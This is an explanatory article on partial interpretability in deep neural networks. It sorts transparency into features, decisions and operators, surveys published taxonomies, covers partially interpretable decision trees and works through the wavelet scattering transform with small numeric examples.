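# Partial and full interpretability in deep networks: transparent features, decisions and operators

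## What a deep network computes and what can be made transparent

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that applies many simple operations one after another. Its designers fix the sequence of operations, and a computer then adjusts the numbers inside them, often many millions, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks classify images, transcribe speech and write text. Anyone who has a network's numbers can inspect every multiplication that leads from a photograph to the label "dog", and could in principle repeat the calculation by hand.

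It is hard to understand why a deep network gives an image a particular label, even when every step of the computation is known. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) observes that listing all of a network's operations and parameters always gives a complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that list would include about $5\times10^7$ learned parameters and about $10^{10}$ arithmetic operations per image. A person doing one operation a second would need over three hundred years to finish, and would then have the label but no shorter account of what in the image led to it.

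Interpretability researchers look for that shorter account but do not agree on what counts as one. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) found no clear consensus on a definition of interpretability. Many networks called "interpretable" are only partly transparent. People may know how the network extracts features from the input, how it combines features into a decision, or what each internal operation does. A network is *partially interpretable* when at least one of these three parts is transparent and at least one is not. This three-way split is a convenient way to sort the work, since the field has no standard classification.

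### Layers, weights and training

The basic unit is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define as a function of the form

$$\nu(x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b).$$

A neuron takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a *weight*, sums the products, adds one more number $b$ (the *bias*), and passes the total through a fixed *activation function* $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Another is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. A *layer* is a set of neurons with the same inputs, so one can stack their weights into a matrix $W$ and write the whole layer as $\sigma(Wx+b)$. The outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, depth would add nothing, because

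$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2),$$

which is a single layer again.

3Blue1Brown's lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a classifier for handwritten digits that is small enough to follow in full. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. These feed through two hidden layers of 16 neurons each to 10 outputs, one per digit, and the largest output is the prediction. The first hidden layer has 12,560 weights and biases, the second has 272 and the output layer has 170, for a total of 13,002.

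A neuron in the first of the 16-neuron layers could detect an edge at one spot in the image if it had positive weights on a short horizontal strip of pixels, negative weights on the pixels just above and below the strip, and zero weights everywhere else. A bright line along the strip on a dark background would then produce a large weighted sum. A big bright blob would not, because the negative weights would cancel the positive ones. With a bias of $-10$, the weighted sum would have to exceed 10 before the neuron became meaningfully active.

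Nobody sets the 13,002 numbers this way in practice. Training starts from a collection of images $x_i$ with desired outputs $y_i$ and measures how wrong the network $f_\theta$ is, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together:

$$C(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\|^2.$$

The gradient of $C$ is a list of 13,002 numbers, one per weight or bias. 3Blue1Brown explains that the negative gradient gives the small changes to the weights and biases that lower the cost most efficiently. The computer makes these changes and repeats the process many times. Because $C$ depends only on the outputs, two networks that give the same outputs on the training images have the same cost, even if they work differently inside, so nothing in this procedure favours edge detectors over some arrangement that no person would recognise.

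### Features, a decision and a chain of operators

Most of the work on partial interpretability relies on writing the classifier as

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)).$$

The *feature extractor* $\phi$ turns the raw input into a list of numbers called features, and the *decision head* $g$ turns the features into a prediction. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, call it natural to view a deep network this way, as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, reaches the same form from approximation theory, where the prediction is a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k\phi_k(x)$ of features. He also states that if two inputs should get different answers, $\phi$ must give them different features, since $g$ receives only the features.

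The extractor itself is a chain. In Mallat's notation each layer computes $x_j=\rho W_j x_{j-1}$ from the layer before it, where $W_j$ is a linear operator and $\rho$ a simple nonlinearity that acts on each number separately. Hence

$$\phi=\rho W_J\,\rho W_{J-1}\cdots\rho W_1.$$

An *operator* is one step in the network's computation, which can be a matrix multiplication, a threshold such as ReLU, or a convolution. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

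One can split $f$ into $\phi$ and $g$ after any layer. People usually do so just before the last layer, because the head is then a weighted sum. The features and the head have to be interpreted together. Doubling a feature and halving every weight attached to it leaves $f$ unchanged, so the size of a weight in the head is hard to interpret without knowing what the feature measures and on what scale.

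### Three questions about one digit classifier

In the digit network, $\phi$ maps 784 pixels to the 16 numbers in the second hidden layer and $g$ maps those 16 numbers to 10 outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that feature 3 is high when the image contains a loop near the top and feature 8 is high when it contains a vertical stroke on the right. Suppose also that the output for "9" has weight 4 on feature 3, weight 3 on feature 8, bias $-5$ and zero weight on everything else. An image with feature values 0.9 and 0.8 gives

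$$4(0.9)+3(0.8)-5=1.0,$$

and the sigmoid turns this into 0.73. With the loop erased (feature 3 at zero), the total drops to $-2.6$ and the output to about 0.07.

*Feature-level transparency* means knowing what the features measure and how the pixels produce their values, for example that feature 3 responds to loops. *Decision-level transparency* means knowing how the features combine, such as that feature 3 contributed 3.6 to the sum, feature 8 contributed 2.4, and the bias subtracted 5. This is possible even if nobody knows what feature 3 responds to, but the explanation, though correct, would then mention only "feature 3". *Operator-level transparency* means knowing what each step of the computation does, for instance that a given layer compares the image with 16 templates and that the activation function suppresses weak matches. A person could know this about every layer and still not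 know that the templates together detect loops.

These answers cover very different amounts of the network. The head of the digit classifier has 170 of the 13,002 parameters, a little over 1%. The head of a large network is also a small share of the whole, but it is not easy to read. The ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues examined has 2,048 features and sorts images into 1,000 classes, so its last layer has about two million weights.

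### Architecture and trained weights

The *architecture* of a network is everything its designers fix before training, such as the number of layers, their sizes and their activation functions. Training then sets the weights from data. Someone who knows the digit classifier's complete architecture might still expect its layers to detect edges first and then loops. The lesson gives this hope as the reason for the two hidden layers.

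3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* checks whether the first hidden layer of a trained network picks out edges, as expected. The network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but the weights into that layer look almost random, with some loose blobs and no edges. Given an image of pure noise, the network confidently outputs a 5.

The architecture determines some properties of a network's computation, whatever values the weights take. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the convolution's output by the same amount. The digit classifier lacks this property because each pixel has its own weights. Its training also doesn't use the fact that some pixels are neighbours, so one could scramble the 784 pixels in the same way in every image and train an equally good network. This is why the trained classifier has trouble with off-centre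 digits.

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call a reading of a network *generic* if it applies to every setting of the weights, and *specific* if it depends on the network's particular weights and relates them to explicit steps of an algorithm. Because a generic reading holds for any weights, it remains true after training, but it cannot distinguish a digit classifier that works from one with the same architecture and useless weights. Much of the mathematical literature offers only generic readings. Mallat, for example, states that his analysis covers architectures and does not address how the weights are learned.

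### Transparency by design and explanation after training

*Intrinsic* interpretability comes from restricting the network's design so that some part of the network has a known meaning, for example by fixing the filters in $\phi$ in advance or by forcing the decision to pass through named concepts. *Post-hoc* interpretability starts from an already trained network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes its aim as relating the model's predictions to something readily interpretable, such as the input pixels.

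One of the simplest post-hoc methods they discuss, sensitivity analysis, gives each input $x_i$ the score

$$R_i(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

and displays the scores as a heatmap. As Montavon and colleagues note, this measures how the output would vary, so for a car detector it shows what would make the image more or less of a car, which is a different matter from what makes it a car. They are also clear that they want a *functional* understanding, of the input-output behaviour, and do not try to explain the inner workings. Other post-hoc work does try. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a research programme that breaks trained networks into components, proposes a role for each, and tests the proposals.

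One part of a network can be transparent by construction while another needs post-hoc explanation. Wong and colleagues kept the features of a trained network and fitted a new head with only a few nonzero weights per class. The new head can be read directly, but the features are as opaque as before, and the team used post-hoc tools to guess what they respond to. Calling the whole network "intrinsically interpretable" would hide this difference.

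### Faithful explanations and intelligible ones

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it accurately describes what the network computes, and *intelligible* to the degree that a person can follow it. The printout of the digit classifier's formula and its 13,002 numbers is faithful but not intelligible. A person can follow the story that the network combines edges into loops and loops into digits, but the trained network does not work that way.

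Wong and colleagues tested the common habit of explaining a decision by its most heavily weighted features. They used a text classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. With a dense head, which uses all the features, its accuracy was 91.51%. Accuracy fell to 53.10%, close to chance, when the head could use only its five largest-weight features, but was 91.28% when it could use everything except those five. A list of the top five features would therefore have been short and readable but nearly irrelevant to the predictions. With a sparse head, which has few nonzero weights, the top five features alone gave 90.37%, the same accuracy as the full sparse head, so in that case the short list does describe the decision.

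Whether a complete listing can count as an interpretation depends partly on how "interpretation" is defined. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it is overwhelming, because they require explanations to be in understandable terms but don't require that anyone be able to run through them mentally. Length is only part of the problem with the 13,002 numbers, because a weight of 0.31 between two neurons has no name or purpose, whereas programmers wrote the Linux code with both.

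Gilpin and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, and want researchers to judge a method across the whole range from the simplest description to the most complete. They also warn that people's preference for simple descriptions can lead developers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still lists telling accurate explanations from "human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges.

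### What people want transparency for

How much transparency is enough depends on the purpose. A single true observation can be enough to find an error. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and anyone who learns this knows the classifier needs fixing, even without understanding the rest of it. Wong and colleagues studied a comment filter that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of abuse. Using a sparse head, they found that the filter now treated identity words as evidence *against* abuse, and they did not need to know how the network computed its features from the text. Adding the word "christianity" to one insult lowered its toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.48, enough to change the verdict to non-toxic.

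Scientific insight usually requires a fuller interpretation, because the aim is to learn the network's method. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). People would do this with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only by analysing the trained weights.

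Assurance is the most demanding purpose. Montavon and colleagues write that in medicine or self-driving cars, someone has to guarantee that the model relies on the correct features. Such a guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly include in their definition of understanding the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". Neither the digit classifier's 96% accuracy nor a transparent head would have revealed that it would classify noise as a 5. The head would have shown which of the 16 features pushed the output towards 5, but not why noise activated them.

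## How researchers classify interpretable networks

Most published classifications of interpretable networks are based on how much of the model a person can understand, what an explanation is about, or whether people gave the layers a meaning before or after training, rather than on whether the features, the decision or the operators are transparent. The same network can count as interpretable under one scheme and opaque under another, so readers need to know which criterion a label is based on.

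### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that many papers claim it without defining it. He separated *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which gives other useful information about a trained model. The reasons people give for their decisions are post-hoc explanations, because they are unlikely to reveal how the brain produced the decision. He divided transparency into three notions.

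*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person must be able to use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The digit classifier has 12,960 weights, each needing one multiplication and one addition, so a person doing one operation a second would take a little over seven hours per image. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude. No family of models is inherently simulatable, because a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A huge tree can still be quick to use, since each input follows a single path through it.

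*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a tree node might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Because the inputs must also make sense, a short weighted sum over anonymous features fails, and so would the sparse heads that Wong and colleagues fitted to opaque features. Lipton adds that even sensible-looking weights are fragile, because they depend on which other features the model includes. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

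*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. There is no such proof for deep networks. Algorithmic transparency is different from operator-level transparency, despite the similar name. A network whose layers follow the steps of a known algorithm can have transparent operators even if nobody understands how its training behaves.

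Later researchers have kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe simulatability as understanding a model's mechanism within a unified theoretical framework. Their example is a class of radial basis function networks, which mathematicians can derive as the solution to an interpolation problem. Such a network could have thousands of units and still count as simulatable in this sense, though nobody could work through it by hand. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method one of Lipton's notions: decomposability for linear models, simulatability for decision trees, and algorithmic transparency for naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier). This is convenient for a benchmark,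 but it gives a whole family of models a property that, for Lipton, depends on the size of the particular model.

### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues sort explanations by what they explain. An explanation of *processing* covers why a particular input leads to a particular output, like a trace of a program's execution. An explanation of *representation* covers what information the network contains, like a description of a program's data structures. A separate group, *explanation-producing systems*, consists of networks whose architecture makes their behaviour easier to explain. One example is a network with attention, a mechanism that computes how much weight to give each part of the input.

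One way to explain a network's processing is to build a proxy model. LIME, for instance, alters an input in many ways, records the network's outputs and fits a linear model that approximates the network near that input. Another way is to make a salience map, or heatmap, for example by covering parts of an image in turn and recording how much the output changes. Neither method requires looking inside the network, so both can help explain a decision without making the decision head less opaque.

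Researchers who study representation examine whole layers, single neurons or directions in the space of activations. In a common test, they train a simple classifier on the output of an inner layer to perform a new task. Gilpin and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise objects whose inner features also worked for telling bird species apart. The test shows that the layer contains information about birds, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers extract that information from pixels. Explaining representation is therefore only part of feature-level transparency, which also requires an explanation of how the network computes its features.

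Explanation-producing systems fit awkwardly with the other two groups because the label describes how a network became easier to explain, but not which part became easier. Gilpin and colleagues note that designers can target the processing, the representations or some other aspect.

### Meaning assigned before or after training

*Interpretable neural networks*, a 2023 review, divides networks by when they get their meaning. To build a *model-decomposition* network, designers start with a problem that already has a mathematical or physical model, break the conventional method for solving it into steps, and turn the steps into layers. *Semantic* networks get their meaning after they are built, when people attach descriptions to their parts, for instance by visualising convolutional layers or extracting a decision tree.

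One of the review's examples of model decomposition is an ecosystem with $x$ prey and $y$ predators. In outline, the model is

$$\dot x=ax+N_1(x,y),\qquad \dot y=cy+N_2(x,y),$$

where $\dot x$ and $\dot y$ are the rates at which the populations change, $a$ and $c$ describe each species' own growth, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are neural networks that learn from data how the species affect each other. The role of $ax$ is obvious to anyone who knows the equation. $N_1$ and $N_2$ have a known job, but what happens inside them is as obscure as in any other network. So a model-decomposition network can itself be only partly transparent, and its label doesn't reveal this.

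The review argues that the two classes suit different tasks because image classification is hard to express as a mathematical model. This seems too strong, since Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a classifier from a statistical model of texture images. The distinction between "before" and "after" is also unclear, because the semantic class includes networks that combine a graph of known concepts with their layers, which designers would usually have to plan in advance.

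*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal test instead. It classifies a method as intrinsic if the method's interpretable components lie on the main computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. This excludes a separate classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations, because the network would give the same output without it. But being on the path doesn't make a component interpretable. All 16 neurons in the digit classifier's second hidden layer are on the path, and nobody knows what they detect. Researchers have to show separately that the components are interpretable, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted way to measure interpretability.

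They group intrinsic designs under five principles:

- *Functional transparency* uses operations with a clear mathematical meaning.
- *Concept alignment* makes internal variables correspond to human concepts.
- *Representational decomposability* keeps different factors in separate parts of the representation.
- *Explicit modularization* divides the work among modules, with a router that selects which ones process each input.
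- *Latent sparsity induction* encourages training to leave only a few active connections or neurons.

Gao and colleagues stress that these principles overlap, and they classify each method by the mechanism that contributes most directly to its interpretability. Functional transparency is close to operator-level transparency, and concept alignment is close to knowing what the features measure. Modularity and sparsity have no obvious counterpart in the threefold division, because they organise or reduce what there is to interpret without giving it meaning. A sparse feature, for example, may still respond to several unrelated things, as Gao and colleagues warn.

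### Where features, decisions and operators come from

None of these classifications uses features, decisions and operators as its headings. The threefold division collects distinctions from separate literatures.

Work on images often separates features from decisions. *A game method for improving the interpretability of convolution neural network* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits a convolutional network into a feature extraction stage and a decision stage. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) writes a recognition model as a classifier applied to the output of a feature extractor. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes "hybrid" models, in which a network learns intermediate features and a second model predicts from them. If people can understand the features, they serve as one set of explanations,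 and their importance in the second model can serve as another. This comes close to separating feature-level from decision-level transparency.

Researchers disagree about whether feature extraction or the decision stage is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues thought the decision stage was harder, and said others had already found many rules that explain feature extraction. Wan and colleagues report that most research concerns the classifier and the features it receives, while studies of the feature extractor are at an early stage and mainly cover its top layers.

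Some of this disagreement probably comes from where each team divides the network between feature extractor and decision stage. Zhao and colleagues' decision stage contains all the final fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Several such layers in a row are themselves a deep network, which is much harder to interpret than one weighted sum. The classification also depends on whether "explaining the features" means knowing what they respond to or how the extractor computes them.

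Operator-level transparency comes from work that connects networks with algorithms. Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach, which associates the computation itself with an explicit algorithm, with networks that have an interpretable decision process because they decide using concepts or typical examples.

Additive models show why operators need a heading of their own. Such a model predicts with

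$$F(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each function $f_i$ depends on a single input. In the neural versions that Gao and colleagues describe, each $f_i$ is a small neural network. Anyone can plot $f_i$ over the whole range of its input and see, for example, how much a patient's age adds to a predicted risk at every age. The features are then transparent, and so is the decision, which is just a sum. What the neurons inside $f_i$ are doing can remain a mystery.

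### Three meanings of "partial"

"Partially interpretable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that only some of a network's *components* are transparent, such as a transparent head on top of opaque features. Every prediction then passes through both kinds of component, so every explanation leaves the opaque part unexplained.

Interpretability can also be partial across *inputs*. A transparent model handles some inputs and passes the rest to a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow. A person gets the full reason for a decision if the transparent model made it, and no reason otherwise.

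A third use concerns the *weights*. The designers know what each layer is for, but nobody can interpret the weights it learned in training. This can affect every component at once. Zhang and colleagues describe this situation when they distinguish generic from specific readings.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use the word in another way in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*. They split each prediction into a part that an interpretable model attributes to individual features and a part, possibly small, that a black box attributes to interactions between features. For a risk score of 0.9, for example, the interpretable model might contribute 0.8 and the black box 0.1, so a reader would know how much of the score is interpretable. This sense is closest to partial transparency of components, except that the two components run in parallel.

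### Models that defer some inputs

Models that are partial over inputs use an interpretable model for some inputs and a black box for the rest, since a black box is sometimes unnecessary. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) proposes using the interpretable model wherever it predicts as well as the black box, which loses no accuracy. A user who wants more transparency can extend the interpretable model to more inputs, but this loses some accuracy. Part of the motivation is that post-hoc explainers only approximate the decision process, whereas the interpretable model in a hybrid actually makes the decision for the inputs it handles.

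*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) gives a precise definition of partial interpretability for problems with two classes. The interpretable model $f$ outputs 0, 1 or $\bot$. An output of 0 or 1 is the prediction, while $\bot$ means that $f$ defers to the black box, which predicts instead.

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that $f$ handles without deferring to the black box. Because $f$ also determines which inputs are deferred, a person can always see why an input went to the black box. Schwartz and colleagues want explanations to be *sufficient*, meaning that any two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. The path through a decision tree has this property whenever the tree makes the prediction. A local approximation such as LIME does not guarantee it, because users typically don't know where the approximation holds.

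A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by asking a sequence of threshold questions. The simplest of their three methods grows a tree with CART, a standard algorithm, and ignores the black box while doing so. Only afterwards does it choose, leaf by leaf, between the majority label and deferral. For a leaf with $n$ training examples, it defers if

$$e_b+\lambda n<e_{\text{maj}},$$

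where $e_b$ and $e_{\text{maj}}$ are the numbers of errors that the black box and the majority label make there, and $\lambda$ is the price of deferring one example. Suppose a leaf has 100 examples, of which the majority label gets 30 wrong and the black box gets 10 wrong. At $\lambda=0.15$, deferring costs $10+15=25$, which is less than 30, so the tree defers. At $\lambda=0.25$ it costs 35 and the tree keeps the leaf. A higher price therefore gives a model that explains more of its predictions but usually makes more mistakes.

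Their other two methods take the black box into account while building the tree. One changes CART's rule for choosing questions, and the other searches for the best tree directly. Both did only slightly better than the simple method. On a score that averages accuracy over all levels of coverage, the modified CART averaged 85.44 across 15 real datasets and the search 85.39, against 84.84 and 84.86 for two versions of the simple method. These averages exclude two large datasets on which the search ran out of memory, and three artificial puzzles on which the search won because no single feature helps predict the answer. Gaps on individual datasets reached 10.9 percentage points, but the larger gaps occurred on small datasets and did not consistently favour any method.

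Schwartz and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why the simple method does so well. In the easiest case, CART finds the best tree that never defers, with error rate $R^*$, and the black box is equally accurate everywhere. Write $c$ for the black box's error rate plus $\lambda$. The simple method can always defer nowhere or everywhere, so its cost (errors plus the price of deferral) is at most $\min(R^*,c)$. Even an ideal tree has limited room to improve on this. A majority label is wrong on at most half of any leaf, so deferring a leaf can't reduce its cost to less than $2c$ times what it was. The ideal tree's cost is therefore at least $R^*\min(1,2c)$. The gap is widest at $c=R^*$, where it equals

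$$R^*-2(R^*)^2=R^*(1-2R^*)\le\tfrac18.$$

If the best ordinary tree makes 5% errors, the simple method is at most 4.5 percentage points worse than the ideal. The same limit applies when comparing their best trade-offs between error and coverage. The guarantee weakens, and can become useless, if the black box is much better on some regions than on others. On a synthetic dataset built to have this property, both more elaborate methods beat the simple one.

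Schwartz and colleagues then applied the idea to photographs of 200 bird species. They started from a concept bottleneck, a network that predicts named concepts from the image and uses them to predict the species. The usual second stage for this task was a two-layer network with about 60,000 parameters, which is hard to read. They replaced it with a tree of depth 8 over 112 concepts and let the tree defer to an ordinary image classifier. The hybrid matched the original's accuracy, with the tree handling 57% of the images.

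Schwartz and colleagues call this a full explanation for well over half of the data, but it starts from the concepts. Another network still has to predict those concepts from the pixels, and the tree doesn't explain how. The hybrid is therefore only partly interpretable. Its decisions are transparent for 57% of the images, but the concept extractor is opaque throughout, and so are the decisions for the remaining 43%. The matching accuracy also depends on the black box handling those deferred images, so it doesn't show that the tree could replace the second stage for all images.

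### Four borderline cases

The table below applies the threefold division to a concept bottleneck, a heatmap, a *wavelet front end* and an *unrolled solver*. A wavelet front end extracts features with fixed, wave-like filters. An unrolled solver turns each iteration of an algorithm into a layer.

| Case | Features | Decision | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Partly: the concepts have names, but the network that predicts them is opaque | Transparent with a small tree or a short weighted sum, opaque if another network follows | Usually opaque |
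| Wavelet front end | Transparent while the filters stay fixed | Depends on the head | Transparent in the front end |
| Unrolled solver | Partly: intermediate values have a role in the algorithm, but training may change what they mean | Often no separate head, because the last step gives the answer | Each layer has a stated role, but its learned weights may be opaque |
| Heatmap | Opaque | Opaque, apart from a hint about one output | Opaque |

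The categories overlap most clearly in the wavelet front end, where each filter has a known mathematical role and produces a feature with a known meaning, so transparent operators also make the features transparent. In an unrolled solver, each layer has a known role in the algorithm, but the meaning of its weights may be unknown, so the design may be only partially interpretable.

Published classifications differ widely in how they treat heatmaps. Gilpin and colleagues count them as explanations of processing, and Lipton as post-hoc explanations. *Interpretable neural networks* places heatmaps of a network's layers in its semantic class, but acknowledges that the network itself remains a black box. Heatmaps can still be useful. For example, Fan and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow around them, which a map could expose. They also report tests in which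 some methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector and did not depend on the model. Even a map that passes such tests provides little information. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) makes the general point that an explanation can easily be trustworthy if it covers only a little of what the model does.

Some surveys handle the overlaps by allowing several labels per method. Fan and colleagues accept that a method can belong to different classes depending on how one views it. Wan and colleagues label each method by its purpose, the object it explains, the form of the explanation and how researchers obtain it.

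Some networks remain hard to classify even with extra labels. For example, some concept bottlenecks have a side channel, so the head computes $y=f(c,z)$ from named concepts $c$ and unnamed features $z$. Gao and colleagues still classify these designs as intrinsic, with some loss of fidelity. How much the concepts explain depends on how heavily the trained head relies on $z$, and that reliance could range from slight to almost total among networks with the same architecture.

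## Transparent feature extraction

A concept bottleneck for birds might have an output named "red wings". The name describes what the designers wanted the output to measure, but not how the network calculates it from the pixels. If most red-winged birds in the training photographs sit among reeds, the output could rise whenever reeds appear, and the name would be wrong. Other features, such as the average absolute difference between neighbouring samples of a sound recording, have a known computation but no everyday name. A reader can calculate this average by hand, predict which recordings will make it large, and prove that playing a recording backwards leaves it unchanged.

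Names usually come from labels in the training data, or from people who examine a network after training and guess what its features respond to, as they do with language models. Either way, the name is a hypothesis about the feature, and a new input can refute it. A known computation can't be refuted this way, because the computation is the feature. But a formula alone isn't enough, since every neuron in the digit classifier has one. To understand a computation, people need a description short enough to use for predicting how the feature behaves on new inputs.

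### From a wavelet to a scattering coefficient

The *wavelet scattering transform* produces transparent features. It is a convolutional network whose filters are all fixed in advance rather than learned. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) developed its mathematics, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) applied it to images. To compute a feature, the network filters the input and takes the modulus, repeats these two operations, and averages the result.

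The filters are wavelets. A wavelet $\psi$ is a short wave that fades to zero on both sides and whose values add up to zero. Stretching and rotating one wavelet produces a family $\psi_\lambda$, where $\lambda$ gives the scale and direction. The convolution $x\star\psi_\lambda(u)$ measures how strongly the image $x$ oscillates at that scale and direction near the point $u$.

If the image shifts, the filtered image shifts with it. Averaging over all positions would remove this dependence, but the average of $x\star\psi_\lambda$ is always zero because the wavelet sums to zero. Mallat notes that every other linear summary that ignores shifts is also zero, so the network needs a nonlinear step. Scattering uses the modulus $|x\star\psi_\lambda|$, which keeps the size of each complex filtered value and discards its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Bruna and Mallat require an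 operation that commutes with deformations of the image, preserves the signal's size and never increases the distance between two signals. Only the modulus meets these conditions, apart from a constant phase factor.

Averaging $|x\star\psi_\lambda|$ gives a usable number, but loses how the modulus varies from place to place. Scattering recovers some of this by filtering the modulus with a second wavelet and taking the modulus again. Suppose a sound contains two tones, at 1,000 and 1,010 cycles per second, and one wavelet picks up both. The modulus then rises and falls 10 times a second, and a second wavelet tuned to slow changes detects this beat. A sequence of wavelets $p=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m)$ is a *path*, and the result of following it is

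$$U[p]x=\bigl|\cdots\bigl||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\bigr|\cdots\star\psi_{\lambda_m}\bigr|.$$

The last step averages this over a smooth window $\phi_{2^J}$, whose width is about $2^J$ pixels:

$$S_J[p]x=U[p]x\star\phi_{2^J}.$$

The *order* of a coefficient is the number of wavelets on its path. An order-0 coefficient is just a local average of the image.

Few of the infinitely many possible paths carry much energy. Each modulus moves the signal's energy towards lower frequencies, so a path carries very little unless each wavelet is coarser than the one before. In a collection of everyday photographs, Bruna and Mallat found about 99% of the energy on such paths of length three or less. For handwritten digits, they used six directions, three scales and at most two wavelets per path. This gives one coefficient of order 0, 18 of order 1 and 108 of order 2, or 127 numbers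 for each position of the window.

### A four-sample example

A signal with four samples is enough to show what the steps do. Let the signal be cyclic, so that the first sample follows the last, and use the difference filter

$$d[n]=\frac{x[n]-x[n+1]}{2}$$

in place of a wavelet. Its weights, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, add up to zero. The averaging window covers the whole signal.

For the alternating signal $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the differences are also $(1,-1,1,-1)$. They average 0, but their absolute values average 1. Shifting the signal by one sample flips every sign but changes neither the mean of the signal nor the mean absolute difference. The constant signal $(1,1,1,1)$ has mean 1, and its differences are all 0.

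| Signal | Mean (order 0) | Mean absolute difference (order 1) | Same filter applied again (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(-1,1,-1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2,2,-2,-2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The signal $(2,2,-2,-2)$ shows why one pass may not be enough. Its absolute differences are $(0,2,0,2)$, which also average 1, so orders 0 and 1 can't distinguish it from the alternating signal. A second pass distinguishes them, because applying the filter to $(0,2,0,2)$ gives $(-1,1,-1,1)$, with mean absolute value 1, whereas applying it to $(1,1,1,1)$ gives zeros. The order-2 number therefore measures whether the changes in the signal are evenly spread or come in bursts.

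Bruna and Mallat found the same effect in images of textures. They compared a photographed texture with an artificial one that looks very different but has the same Fourier power spectrum, meaning the same energy at every frequency. They measured the distance between the two relative to the random variation within the artificial texture. This ratio was 1 for coefficients of order 1, which means they did not separate the textures, and 5 for coefficients of order 2.

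For textures, the coefficients also have a statistical meaning. Zhang and colleagues start training a texture classifier from a scattering network, and they treat each image as one sample from a random process $X$ whose statistics are the same everywhere in the image. Under this model, $S_J[p]x$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected value of $U[p]X$. The interpretation depends on the model, which suits photographs of gravel much better than street scenes.

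### Shifts, noise and small deformations

Because every step is explicit, Mallat can prove how the features respond to changes in the input. One result is that scattering is *non-expansive*:

$$\|S_Jx-S_Jy\|\le\|x-y\|.$$

The features of two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves, so a small amount of noise can change the features only slightly. The proof shows that no step of the transform increases distances. The wavelets and the averaging window divide the signal's energy between them without adding any, and the modulus can't increase distances because $\bigl||a|-|b|\bigr|\le|a-b|$ for any two numbers. Repeating these steps therefore can't increase distances either. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) extends the result from flat images to signals on general measure spaces.

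The four-sample signals obey this inequality. The alternating and constant signals differ by 2 in two samples, so they are $\sqrt8\approx2.83$ apart. $S_J$ repeats each average at all four positions, so their features are also exactly $\sqrt8$ apart. The alternating signal and its shift are 4 apart, but their features are identical.

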